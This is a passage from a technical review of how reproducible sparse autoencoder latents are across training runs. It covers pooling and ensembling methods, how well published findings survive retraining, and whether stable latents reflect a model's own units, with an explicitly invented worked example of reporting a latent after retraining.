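The result of the second step depends on the order of the runs. For example, if three decoder vectors lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees and enter in that order, the pool keeps the first and third but drops the second, because its cosine with the first is 0.77. If the vector at 40 degrees comes first, the pool keeps only that one. Latents from earlier runs therefore have priority, and the pool can lose one of two distinct latents that lie within 46 degrees of each other.

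The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, whose explained variance is 0.892 in this setting. An SAE built from the 16,384 latents least likely to reappear did worse than one that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. The paper gives inconsistent results for a third SAE, built by sampling the pool at random, which matches an ordinary SAE in one passage and does somewhat worse in others.

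Four benchmark scores compare the pooled dictionary with an ordinary TopK SAE:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation by deleting 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disabling one concept's probe, and no others, by deleting 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

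The pooled SAE scores slightly better on detection and explanation and slightly worse on both deletion tests. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so they support only the conclusion that pooling does little harm.

Four source runs are enough for most of the selected latents to have high reappearance probabilities, and the share of run-specific latents keeps falling as the pool grows. Estimates from four runs are rough, though, because each latent can be checked against only three other runs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.5 has a one-in-eight chance of matching in all three.

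Pooling more runs can't fill the new dictionary with stable latents alone, because about 8,500 of the 16,384 latents in one run are stable, and they are largely the same ones in every run. The other slots have to go to latents that recur less often. In the example Gerasimov and colleagues show, the selected latents had probabilities of about 0.3 or more before the final training.

The final training then caused the drift mentioned earlier towards less reproducible directions. The loss has no term for recurrence, so training can move a latent away from a recurring direction if that reduces the reconstruction error.

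Even so, the pooled dictionaries had far fewer run-specific latents than a single run while keeping a high explained variance. Changing the loss of a single run did not achieve this. Giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little could reduce instability, but it also substantially reduced explained variance. The researchers therefore claim only that stability and reconstruction need not conflict when a dictionary draws on many runs. Their results don't show that one run could achieve both.

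### What selection by recurrence discards

Across the nine Pythia dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, about 103,000 latents have no match in any other run, which is more than three times the width of one dictionary. They also compare encoders when matching latents, so a pool based only on decoder vectors would contain fewer unmatched latents. A dictionary of the original width that favours latents found in several runs would still leave out nearly all of the unmatched ones.

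The lost latents would include the rarest ones and some with a clear meaning, such as the Pythia latent for country names in court citations and the protein model's zinc-binding latents. A rare latent hardly affects the average reconstruction error, so the pooled SAE's unchanged explained variance does not show that these latents are dispensable.

Selection can also remove a whole region of activation space that every run covers. Suppose each run places 20 latents in the same ten-dimensional subspace, pointing in different random directions. By the earlier calculation, each has about a 15% chance of a match above 0.7 in another run. A rule that keeps only latents whose chance of such a match is above 30% would reject all 20 from every run, leaving the new dictionary with no latents for that subspace.

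The final training would probably move some latents back into that subspace in new, arbitrary directions, which would look like the drift that Gerasimov and colleagues observed. Keeping one run's complete set of latents for the subspace would avoid the gap, but it would require grouping latents by subspace before scoring them, and the directions would still be specific to that run.

### Averaging runs and fitting what is left over

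Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every latent. An ensemble in their sense is a weighted sum of the reconstructions of *J* SAEs:

$$\hat h = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \alpha_j \bigl( W^{(j)}_{\text{dec}}\, z^{(j)} + b^{(j)}_{\text{dec}} \bigr).$$

This is the same as one large dictionary that contains the decoder vectors from all the runs, with the latent values of run *j* multiplied by α_j. Eight runs of 16,128 latents make a dictionary of 129,024.

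In the simpler of their two methods, the SAEs differ only in their starting weights and every α_j is 1/*J*, so the ensemble averages the SAEs' reconstructions. In the earlier example of a plane, two runs exactly reconstruct the unit vector at 30 degrees, each with a different pair of latents. The average of the two reconstructions is also exact, but it uses all four latents, each at half its original value.

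Averaging reduces error because the runs make partly different mistakes. If *B* is the squared error that would remain after averaging infinitely many runs, and *V* is the variation between runs, the expected error with *J* runs is

$$B + \frac{V}{J}.$$

On Pythia-160M, the squared error fell from 33.0 for one run to 24.7 for eight. Solving for the two terms gives *B* ≈ 23.5, so about 70% of a single run's error would remain however many runs were averaged. On Gemma 2 2B, the error fell from 717 to 234, and *B* is about 165, or 23% of a single run's error. Errors therefore differ much more between runs on Gemma than on Pythia.

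The other method, boosting, trains the SAEs in sequence. The first learns to reconstruct the activations, and each later one learns to reconstruct the error left by those before it. The ensemble adds up their outputs. If the first SAE reconstructs (5, 4) as (4.5, 4.2), the second receives (0.5, −0.2). Later SAEs tend to learn narrower latents. On Pythia, a latent in the first SAE fired on words associated with programming, while one in the last fired on specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

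The table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with one of their member SAEs and with a single SAE that has eight times as many latents. Stability is each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in four other training runs, averaged over the dictionary. Hours are for one H100 GPU.

| | Pythia-160M: explained variance | Stability | Hours | Gemma 2 2B: explained variance | Stability | Hours |
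|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.906 | 0.677 | 5.7 | 0.920 | 0.581 | 11.1 |
| One SAE, eight times as wide | 0.987 | 0.204 | 29.5 | 0.948 | 0.268 | 59.7 |
| Average of eight | 0.929 | 0.731 | 45.7 | 0.974 | 0.633 | 88.9 |
| Boosting, eight SAEs | 0.998 | 0.680 | 48.3 | 0.995 | 0.583 | 125.4 |

Boosting reconstructs best on both models. The gain in stability from averaging is less convincing, because every latent in an averaged ensemble comes from an ordinary SAE. Each of the four other training runs is an ensemble of eight, so the stability measure searches 32 SAEs for a match instead of four. A latent with a 20% chance of a match in any one SAE has a 59% chance of at least one match among four and a 99.9% chance among 32. The score can therefore rise without any latent becoming more reproducible. Boosted ensembles are also matched against 32 SAEs, yet their stability is at most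 0.003 above that of a single SAE.

The wide SAE is also a weak baseline for stability. Its score of 0.204 on Pythia is barely above the chance level of about 0.18 for a search that large. Gadgil and colleagues trained it to match the number of active latents in the boosted ensemble, whose eight SAEs with *k* = 128 can together activate up to 1,024 latents on a 768-dimensional vector. That many active latents place little constraint on the directions. Gerasimov and colleagues kept *k* at 64 and still found 43% of latents stable in GPT-2 dictionaries four times their usual width.

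An averaged ensemble contains several copies of the latents that recur across runs. Choi and colleagues found that copies can inflate agreement scores. Copies can also make deleting latents less effective. If each latent has a copy in all eight runs, deleting 20 latents may remove only two or three distinct directions. On Pythia-160M, the score for disabling one concept's probe was 0.264 for a single SAE, 0.016 for the average of eight, and 0.270 with boosting.

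Duplicate latents do no harm when the task is to find one good detector. On Gemma, the best single latent in the averaged ensemble classified reviews by sentiment with 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for the best latent in one SAE. The ensemble was also ahead on the other three classification tasks, although the confidence intervals overlap there. An SAE eight times as wide, which also gives the search more candidates, did no better than the ordinary one on most of these tasks.

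### Rewarding agreement during training

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train *N* SAEs side by side and add a term to their loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl( 1 - \text{MMCS}(D_i, D_j) \bigr).$$

*D_i* is the decoder of SAE *i*, and MMCS is the average nearest-neighbour cosine similarity. For two SAEs with an MMCS of 0.7 and a weight α of 3, the term adds 0.9 to the loss, which training can lower by aligning the two SAEs' latents. Mutual feature regularisation combines this penalty with a rule that restarts an SAE if too many of its latents stay inactive early in training.

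The motivation came from synthetic data with 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, on which Marks and colleagues trained two ordinary TopK SAEs. Latents with a close match in the other SAE tended to lie closer to a true direction (correlation 0.625), but one cluster of latents agreed across the two SAEs and resembled no true direction. Some starting weights produced about 15 such latents per SAE and others about five. These latents rarely fired, so the researchers could identify a bad start by its inactive latents, often within 100 steps. Restarting such runs raised the correlation to 0.668. Adding the penalty to the restarts changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

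They trained five SAEs together on GPT-2, each with 3,072 latents and a different *k* from 6 to 30. The reconstruction error fell by 17.5% at *k* = 6 but rose by 8.6% at *k* = 30. They report a 21.21% improvement at *k* = 6 because they divide the reduction by the new error instead of the old one. The penalty seems to improve the sparsest SAEs and somewhat worsen the densest.

A second measure, GPT-2's next-token loss with the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the original activations, improved at every *k*. The loss was 9.4 to 10.1 with the penalty and 9.7 to 10.8 without it. These SAEs were still poor, since the intact model's loss was 3.12 and uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. They had trained on only 2 million tokens, and it is unclear whether the penalty would still help SAEs that preserve most of the model's performance.

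Agreement between jointly trained SAEs is also much weaker evidence that a latent reflects something in the model than agreement between independently trained ones. Suppose a latent for a real feature recurs in an independent run 90% of the time and an artefact recurs 10% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by nine. If the penalty raises these rates to 95% and 80%, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. In the plane example, the penalty could bring two dictionaries rotated by 60 degrees to the same three directions, but another starting point would lead the pair to a different three.

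A fair test would be to train a second pair independently, from new starting weights, and compare its latents with those of the first pair. Marks and colleagues don't report such a test. For SAEs trained on brain recordings, they give the distance between decoder matrices, apparently without matching the latents first, so the figure depends on the order of the latents. Even agreement between independently trained SAEs can mislead, since the cluster of false latents in their synthetic data also appeared in SAEs trained without the penalty.

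### Cost compared with one wider dictionary

Gadgil and colleagues timed SAE training on Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and the one-layer GELU-1L. An SAE with eight times as many latents took five to six times as long to train as an ordinary one. Averaging eight SAEs took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as training that wide SAE, and boosting took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. On a fourth model, Pythia-70M, the wide SAE took about eleven times as long as an ordinary one, nearly as long as the average of eight. Eight GPUs can train the SAEs for an average simultaneously, in the time it takes to train one. Boosting can't do this because each SAE needs the errors of the previous ones.

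Joint training requires the computation to train every SAE, plus the computation to compare them. For each pair of SAEs, every step computes the cosines between all latents of one and all latents of the other, and five SAEs form ten pairs. With 16,384 latents per SAE and batches of 8,192 activations, comparing one pair takes about twice as many multiplications as encoding the batch once with one SAE, and this ratio grows with the width.

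Based on the timings for the first three models, a pool of four runs would take less time than the eight-times-wider SAE, and a pool of ten would take 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as that SAE. The pooled dictionary then takes less work to explain, because it has 16,384 latents instead of about 130,000.

A wide dictionary may still contain more reproducible latents. The GPT-2 dictionaries with 65,536 latents at layer 7 have about 28,000 stable ones, more than the pooled dictionary's width. A single wide run doesn't show which latents are stable, so finding them takes more wide runs or a classifier like the one by Lim and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues benchmarked their pooled SAE only against an ordinary one of the same width, so it is unknown how it compares with a wide SAE given equal compute.

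## Which findings hold when the dictionary is retrained

Most published findings from SAEs come from a single dictionary. A finding may be that a latent with a certain meaning exists, that a few latents predict some property of the input, that editing a latent changes the model's output, or that latents in several layers form a circuit. Retraining affects these four kinds of finding differently, and few studies have repeated any of them with a new dictionary.

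### A named latent exists

Claims about a single latent are the most likely to fail when the dictionary is retrained, because the new run may not learn that latent. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, a random latent had only a 42% chance of matching one in another run.

Whether a feature counts as recovered also depends on the similarity cut-off. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries with three seeds on data with known true features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least cos(θ/3) with it, where θ is the angle between the two closest true features. If θ is 60°, the cut-off is cos 20°, or about 0.94.

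Whether a feature was recovered differed between seeds for 55% of the features, while the features' mean best cosine changed by at most 0.0054. If every feature had the same independent chance *p* of recovery in each of three runs, the expected share of features with differing results would be 3*p*(1 − *p*). This share is at most 75%, and it equals 55% when *p* is about 0.24 or 0.76. A finding about how many features a dictionary recovers can therefore hold in every run even though the recovered features differ.

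Tajfar and Tajfar also proved conditions under which a "recovered" verdict must still hold after a given change to the dictionary. These conditions gave no useful guarantee for any feature when the dictionary was retrained with a different seed. The experiments include no real language model, and AI agents drafted most of the work under the authors' direction, so the 55% is best taken as an illustration of the problem.

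Claims about groups of latents can also fail when the dictionary is retrained. Choi and colleagues clustered the latents of one CLIP dictionary by direction, then counted how many latents from other runs fell into each cluster. For their widest dictionaries, the rank correlation between cluster sizes in different runs was 0.95 for ConSDL and 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. A claim like "this dictionary has more latents for animals than for vehicles" might therefore hold across ConSDL runs but not across Matryoshka SAE runs.

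### A few latents predict a property

Probing is more robust because the researcher chooses the latents again in each dictionary. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the probe ranks latents by how differently they fire on positive and negative training examples, then uses either the top latent's value alone or a classifier fitted to the top five.

The table shows their results for CLIP with 12,288 latents and about 128 active on each input. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, averaged over six image datasets. The ± figures are standard deviations across three seeds.

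| SAE type | Mean matched cosine between runs | Score with one latent | Score with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.53 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.53 ± 0.00 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.52 ± 0.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.69 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.00 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
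| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.00 |

The scores change little between seeds, even for the Matryoshka SAE, whose latents hardly match from run to run. For a given class, each run seems to contain some latent that detects it about equally well. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that scores stayed stable while latents changed when they varied the amount of training data.

On GPT-2 and Pythia, the scores are averages over 113 tasks, and their standard deviation across seeds rounds to 0.00 in every case. These stable averages don't show that the probe for any one concept is stable, because averaging hides some of the variation. If the score on each task varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.05/√113, or about 0.0047.

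The differences are larger on individual image datasets. For iSAE with 3,072 latents, the score for detecting types of food with one latent was 0.25 ± 0.04. This spread is large relative to the score, even though the score is an average over 101 categories.

These results support claims such as "one latent in this kind of dictionary can detect golden retrievers with a score of about 0.5", but not that a particular latent is the model's golden retriever detector, since the latent selected in each run may be unrelated to those selected in other runs.

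### Changing a latent changes behaviour

The effect of steering after retraining depends on how close the new decoder vector is to the old one. If a researcher steers with strength 5 and the match in a new run has a cosine of 0.7 with the original, which passes the usual cut-off, the new edit moves the activations 3.5 along the original direction and 3.6 perpendicular to it. Raising the strength to 7.1 restores the full push of 5 along the original direction but increases the perpendicular part to 5.1, so the side effects can be as large as the intended effect.

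The best evidence on deletion is Li's test on vision models, in which only 12% to 70% of matched pairs had similar effects on the output.

In Jedryszek and Crook's steering experiment, the weight penalty roughly doubled the success rate, but they did not measure variation between runs. They steered with each explained latent on three prompts, and a language model rated from 1 to 5 how much closer the text had moved to the latent's described concept. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

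Jedryszek and Crook's significance test treats all 1,455 texts as independent evidence, although the texts come from 485 latents and apparently from two dictionaries, one trained with the penalty and one without it. The result could therefore reflect the penalty or a difference between the two runs. The same applies to their finding that explanation scores predicted steering success better with the penalty (a rank correlation of 0.144, against 0.060 without it). They had trained three seeds per condition to measure how many latents recur, so they could probably have steered with the other two seeds without training new SAEs.

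None of the studies discussed so far repeats an unlearning experiment with a retrained SAE. In unlearning, researchers suppress a set of latents to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. A retrained SAE might spread that knowledge over different latents, so the researchers would have to select the set again and check that suppressing it removes at least as much of the knowledge as before.

### PhysSAE and the seeds it compares

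Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a causal effect that is stable even though the latents are not. They trained small networks to solve six physics equations, such as the equation for how heat spreads. For each equation, they trained three networks from different seeds, and on each network they trained three SAEs with 512 latents.

For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they picked the latent whose activation correlated best with it. They then removed that latent's contribution and measured how the network's output changed at each point in space and time. Their main score is the smallest share of the domain that contains 80% of the total change, so a lower score means a more localised effect.

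| Equation | Mean matched cosine between SAE seeds | Share of domain with 80% of the effect | Difference from control latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.364 | 0.165 ± 0.23 | −0.025 |
| Burgers | 0.371 | 0.374 ± 0.18 | +0.005 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.364 | 0.476 ± 0.29 | +0.043 |
| Convection, slow | 0.353 | 0.366 ± 0.24 | +0.049 |
| Convection, fast | 0.331 | 0.373 ± 0.33 | +0.125 |
| Schrödinger | 0.336 | 0.179 ± 0.11 | −0.013 |

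The matched cosines are close to chance. For 512 latents in 128 dimensions, the best cosine between unrelated directions is about 0.31 by the approximate formula given earlier. Only 1% to 2% of the latents have a match above 0.7.

Patil and colleagues conclude that the localisation belongs to the network rather than to the particular dictionary, but they compute it from only the first of each network's three SAEs and report no comparison across SAE seeds. They also state that the score's standard deviation across network seeds is below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table they cite shows spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. Those spreads may also include differences between physical quantities, and the paper doesn't report the variation between seeds separately.

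The score itself also depends very little on the decoder vector. The network's last layer is linear, so removing latent *k* changes the output at position *x* and time *t* by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,\bigl(W_{\text{out}}\, d_k\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the same at every point, so the change in output has the same shape as the latent's activation. The score therefore measures how concentrated the latent's firing is. A new SAE would give a similar score if one of its latents fired in the same region, whatever that latent's direction.

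The control experiment is hard to interpret because the paper's definition of its measure conflicts with its discussion. Patil and colleagues compared each chosen latent with ten others that have similar average activations, and they define a negative difference as meaning that the chosen latent is more localised. The differences were positive for four of the six equations, so by that definition the controls were more localised, but the discussion treats the positive differences as favourable. Other figures in the paper support the definition. About 15% to 28% of the latents are active at a typical point, so the average latent is active on 15% to 28% of the domain and can't have an effect outside it. The chosen latents for the same four equations need 37% to 48% of the domain to cover just 80% of their effect.

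Repeating the analysis with the second and third SAEs would be cheap, since all the experiments together took 1.2 hours on one GPU.

### Latents form a circuit

A circuit depends on several latents, so it is less likely to recur in full than any one of them. If each of five latents independently had a 42% chance of a match in a new run, all five would have matches in about 1.3% of new runs. With a 95% chance each, all five would in 77%. For the circuit to recur, the links between the latents would also have to stay the same.

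*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) directly tests links across seeds. An attribution graph shows how strongly each latent at one layer contributes to latents at a later layer on a given input. If *J* is the linear map that approximates how activations at the earlier layer affect those at the later one, the link from latent *i* at the earlier layer to latent *j* at the later layer has strength $e_j^\top J d_i$ per unit of *i*'s activation.

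One way to transfer this link to another run is to replace each latent with its one-to-one match. The test also tried writing each decoder and encoder vector of run A as a non-negative sum of a few vectors from run B:

$$d_i \approx \sum_k M_{ki}\, d'_k, \quad e_j \approx \sum_l N_{jl}\, e'_l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e_j^\top J d_i \approx \sum_{k,l} N_{jl}\, M_{ki}\; e_l'^\top J d'_k .$$

The earlier example of a plane shows why this helps, since run A's vector at 0 degrees is the sum of run B's vectors at 60 and 300 degrees. If the later latent responds to (4, 2), run A's link to it has strength 4. The links from run B's two latents have strengths 3.73 and 0.27, which add up to 4, but one-to-one matching would have to choose one of them.

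Across 30 ordered pairs of runs with different seeds, sparse sums of vectors from the other run reached a graph reconstruction score of 0.57 on 1,024 held-out positions, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching. A single vector from the other run was enough for only 20% of the decoder vectors.

Much of the agreement depends on latents that don't fire. If the target graph keeps only the latents above the activation cut-off, the score for the sparse sums falls by 0.38, to 0.47. (This implies a score of 0.85 before masking, so the comparison apparently uses a different reference from the one behind the 0.57.) Restoring the tenth of latents nearest to the cut-off recovers 73% of the drop. For two runs that differ in data order, the score falls almost as much, by 0.34. So even if the second run has the right directions for a link, the latents that carry it may fall just below the cut-off on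 that input and be left out of the graph.

This may explain why sums of latents helped so little in Li's experiments. Unlike the unmasked score, his test required the substitutes to fire on the same patches as the original.

Researchers also build circuits from transcoders, which use sparse latents to predict a feedforward block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their initial seed. In most settings, more than half of the latents that recurred were neuron features, which closely reproduce a single neuron of the block. Widening the transcoders added few new latents that recurred. The paper compared individual latents, so it is still unknown whether the links between them recur.

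*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors from public SAEs and rebuilds them with new example prompts, but it doesn't retrain the SAEs. It links latents in different layers if they fire on the same prompts and their decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.10. It then keeps the 30 links most specific to a behaviour such as sycophancy, averages the decoder vectors of the linked latents at each layer, and steers with the averages. With new example prompts, the steering vectors and the change in behaviour stayed the same.

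Replacing the trained SAE with a random projection still reduced toxicity on Gemma by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method, so part of that effect may not depend on the particular dictionary and might survive retraining. On the other tasks, the random version failed to steer without damaging the text. Retraining might also change the links the method finds between layers, because the Gemma SAEs come from Gemma Scope, whose shared seed could raise the cosines used to find them.

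### Reporting one latent after three more runs

Suppose a paper reports that latent 4,117 represents court citations, and that setting it to zero raises the model's loss on court opinions by 0.12. To test this, the researchers train three more SAEs with the same settings but new starting weights and a new data order. The original run shouldn't count towards the match rate, because they chose the latent for its behaviour in that run.

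In each new run, the researchers measure the effect of zeroing the latent whose direction best matches the original latent's. They separately measure the effect of zeroing the latent that best detects court citations, which they choose by a rule fixed in advance. All figures in this example are invented.

| Run | Decoder cosine of best match | Encoder cosine | Match at 0.7? | Loss increase, best match | Loss increase, best detector |
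|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New run 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Yes | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| New run 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 | Yes | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| New run 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The restated claim could read:

In one SAE, a latent fires on court citations, and zeroing it raises the loss on court opinions by 0.12. Two of three retrained SAEs had a latent matching it, with encoder and decoder cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Zeroing the latent closest to the original in each retrained SAE raised the loss by 0.11, 0.07 and 0.01, so the original finding did not hold in the third run. Zeroing the latent that best detected court citations raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three runs.

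The summary has to include the failed run, because averaging only the two runs with a match would raise the closest latent's average effect from 0.063 to 0.09 and hide the failure. The last sentence of the restated claim applies to any latent that detects citations, so it can hold even though the original latent didn't recur.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the match rate. With two matches out of three, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9% to 99%. Even three out of three is compatible with a true rate of 30%. Showing that a latent almost always recurs would take dozens of runs, but three are often enough to show that it doesn't.

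## Whether stable latents are the model's own units

A latent that appeared in dozens of retrained dictionaries would be a reliable result of training SAEs on that model, but it might not be a unit the model computes with. Researchers disagree about how a latent's stability relates to whether the model uses it as a unit, partly because they want different things from a dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories, which researchers can subdivide as needed. They mainly argue that hoping to list a model's features assumes that one objective decomposition exists and that SAEs find it. Disagreement between runs is evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which, since a model could have a true list of features that SAEs miss.

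Song and colleagues conclude from the same disagreement that the field should prioritize agreement between runs. If each run produces different latents, researchers have to explain thousands of them again for each new dictionary, and laboratories can't build on each other's findings. Much of this argument would hold even if the latents were not the model's own units. Astronomers benefit from using the same 88 constellations, although the stars in a constellation may be far apart.

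Gerasimov and colleagues argue that part of what recurs across runs is a subspace rather than a set of directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues raise a different objection, that latents can fail to be the model's units even when runs with different seeds agree.

### Agreement at one width

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7. But canonical units would also have to be complete and atomic, and the researchers tested both properties by comparing SAEs of different widths.

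Their test of completeness is called stitching:

1. Take one latent from a wide SAE and add its contribution to a narrow SAE's reconstruction.
2. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already covered that information and the sum now counts it twice.
3. Trying every combination would take too long, so sort the latents by their highest cosine with any latent in the narrow dictionary. Those below 0.7 count as novel.
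4. Add the novel latents, then swap the others for their counterparts in the narrow dictionary, exchanging groups of similar latents together.

For example, suppose the activation vector is (3, 2) and the narrow SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 2) brings the error to 0, while adding one that contributes (3, 0) raises it to 13.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the narrowest, and adding them all to the narrow SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them is the "make sure" latent described earlier. The narrow SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where that latent fires and 2.70 on other inputs. The wide SAE has a smaller gap, 2.52 against 2.23. Stitching also worked between two Gemma Scope SAEs, but the useful cut-off there was 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the cut-off for calling a latent novel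 depends on the dictionaries.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### Latents made of other latents

Training a wide SAE for sparsity encourages it to merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal strength, a single "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.707 with each, just over the cut-off, so stitching would link it to both. Leask and colleagues found latents in wide dictionaries that resembled several latents in a narrower one.

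To take such latents apart, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. Replacing the meta-SAE's latents with the ordinary SAE's and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

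This is good evidence that wide dictionaries contain latents related to several broader ones, but weaker evidence that the model has no Einstein unit. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Even if the model had an Einstein unit, it would be useful for its direction to point partly towards "scientist" and "German", because later layers that respond to scientists could then respond to Einstein without learning him separately. Telling the two cases apart would require testing whether later layers respond to the part of the Einstein direction that the broader latents don't explain.

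Whichever reading is right, the finding is compatible with the 94% match between SAEs of the same width, because a latent can recur across seeds at one width and still not persist at the next. In the CLIP dictionaries of Choi and colleagues, for example, the golden retriever latent became six latents.

### A mistake that every run makes

A sparsity level that is wrong in every run can cause the same error in all of them. Recurrence would be strong evidence that a latent is real if independent runs rarely shared errors.

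In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) study what happens when *k* is too small. They built data from five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made the first tend to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with *k* = 2 learned all five correctly. They then lowered *k* to 1.8, which is possible because *k* is an average in BatchTopK, and started the SAE from the correct dictionary. During training, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first. When the correlation was negative instead, the latents gained a negative component. The researchers expect that in a language model, a latent for French poetry would similarly gain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

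The cause is the loss itself. A case with two features, based on the probabilities in one of their examples, shows why:

- The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%. Neither occurs on the rest. Every active feature has strength 1.
- With *k* = 1, the true dictionary reconstructs the inputs with one feature exactly and misses one feature on the inputs with both. Its average squared error is 0.4.
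- A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and another pointing halfway between the two has an error of 0.

All the data lie on two rays, so any dictionary with zero error must contain exactly these two directions. Every run that trains well would find the same two latents, with a cosine of 1 between runs, even though one of them would be a blend, not one of the model's own units.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true *k* of 11, SAEs with *k* = 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same *k*. Researchers who choose between SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simple case, that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when *k* is too small, so gradient descent does not settle on it, wherever training begins.

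Their results don't show whether the wrong runs agreed with one another. In one toy experiment, they trained five SAEs from different seeds at each setting, but used them to put error bars on a summary score, not to match latents. The proof doesn't settle the question either, because leaving the true dictionary can lead to one blended dictionary, as in the two-feature case, or to many. In other synthetic tests, some runs, such as those of the matching-pursuit SAEs, agreed more with each other than with the true dictionary.

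The summary score brings the problem to real models. It is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors in a dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{F(F-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert.$$

Latents that have absorbed pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so the score rises when *k* is wrong. In the toy models, it was lowest at the true *k*. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once *k* fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents to detect known concepts also worked best when *k* was near 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too small a *k*.

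Agreement between runs favors a smaller *k*. In the tests by Song and colleagues, who propose choosing *k* where agreement is highest, agreement on Gemma 2 2B peaked at 80. If 200 is closer to the correct value for Gemma, then choosing *k* by agreement selects a dictionary whose tighter sparsity constraint makes its latents both recur more across runs and blend more features. The two groups' experiments differ in more than *k*, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that their score often has a broad minimum and is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. Still, maximal agreement can't identify the correct *k* without an independent check.

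### SAEs trained on a random network

Shared training bias can't fully explain stable latents, however, because far fewer latents were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights.

Other common measures of SAE quality do much worse at this test. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, explanation scores for the latents and reconstruction scores were similar for the random and trained models. A random network still responds differently to different tokens, so a latent that fires on a single word can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract a latent is, in addition to how well it can be explained.

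*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compared SAEs from a trained and a random Pythia-1B, and the results varied with the measure. SAEs from the trained model had only slightly higher explanation scores but were much better at detecting known concepts. SAEs from the random model scored higher on a test of disabling one concept's probe without harming the others.

In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several evaluations. If two of these SAEs had independent starts, their directions would match only at chance level, so a comparison across seeds would easily detect such SAEs.

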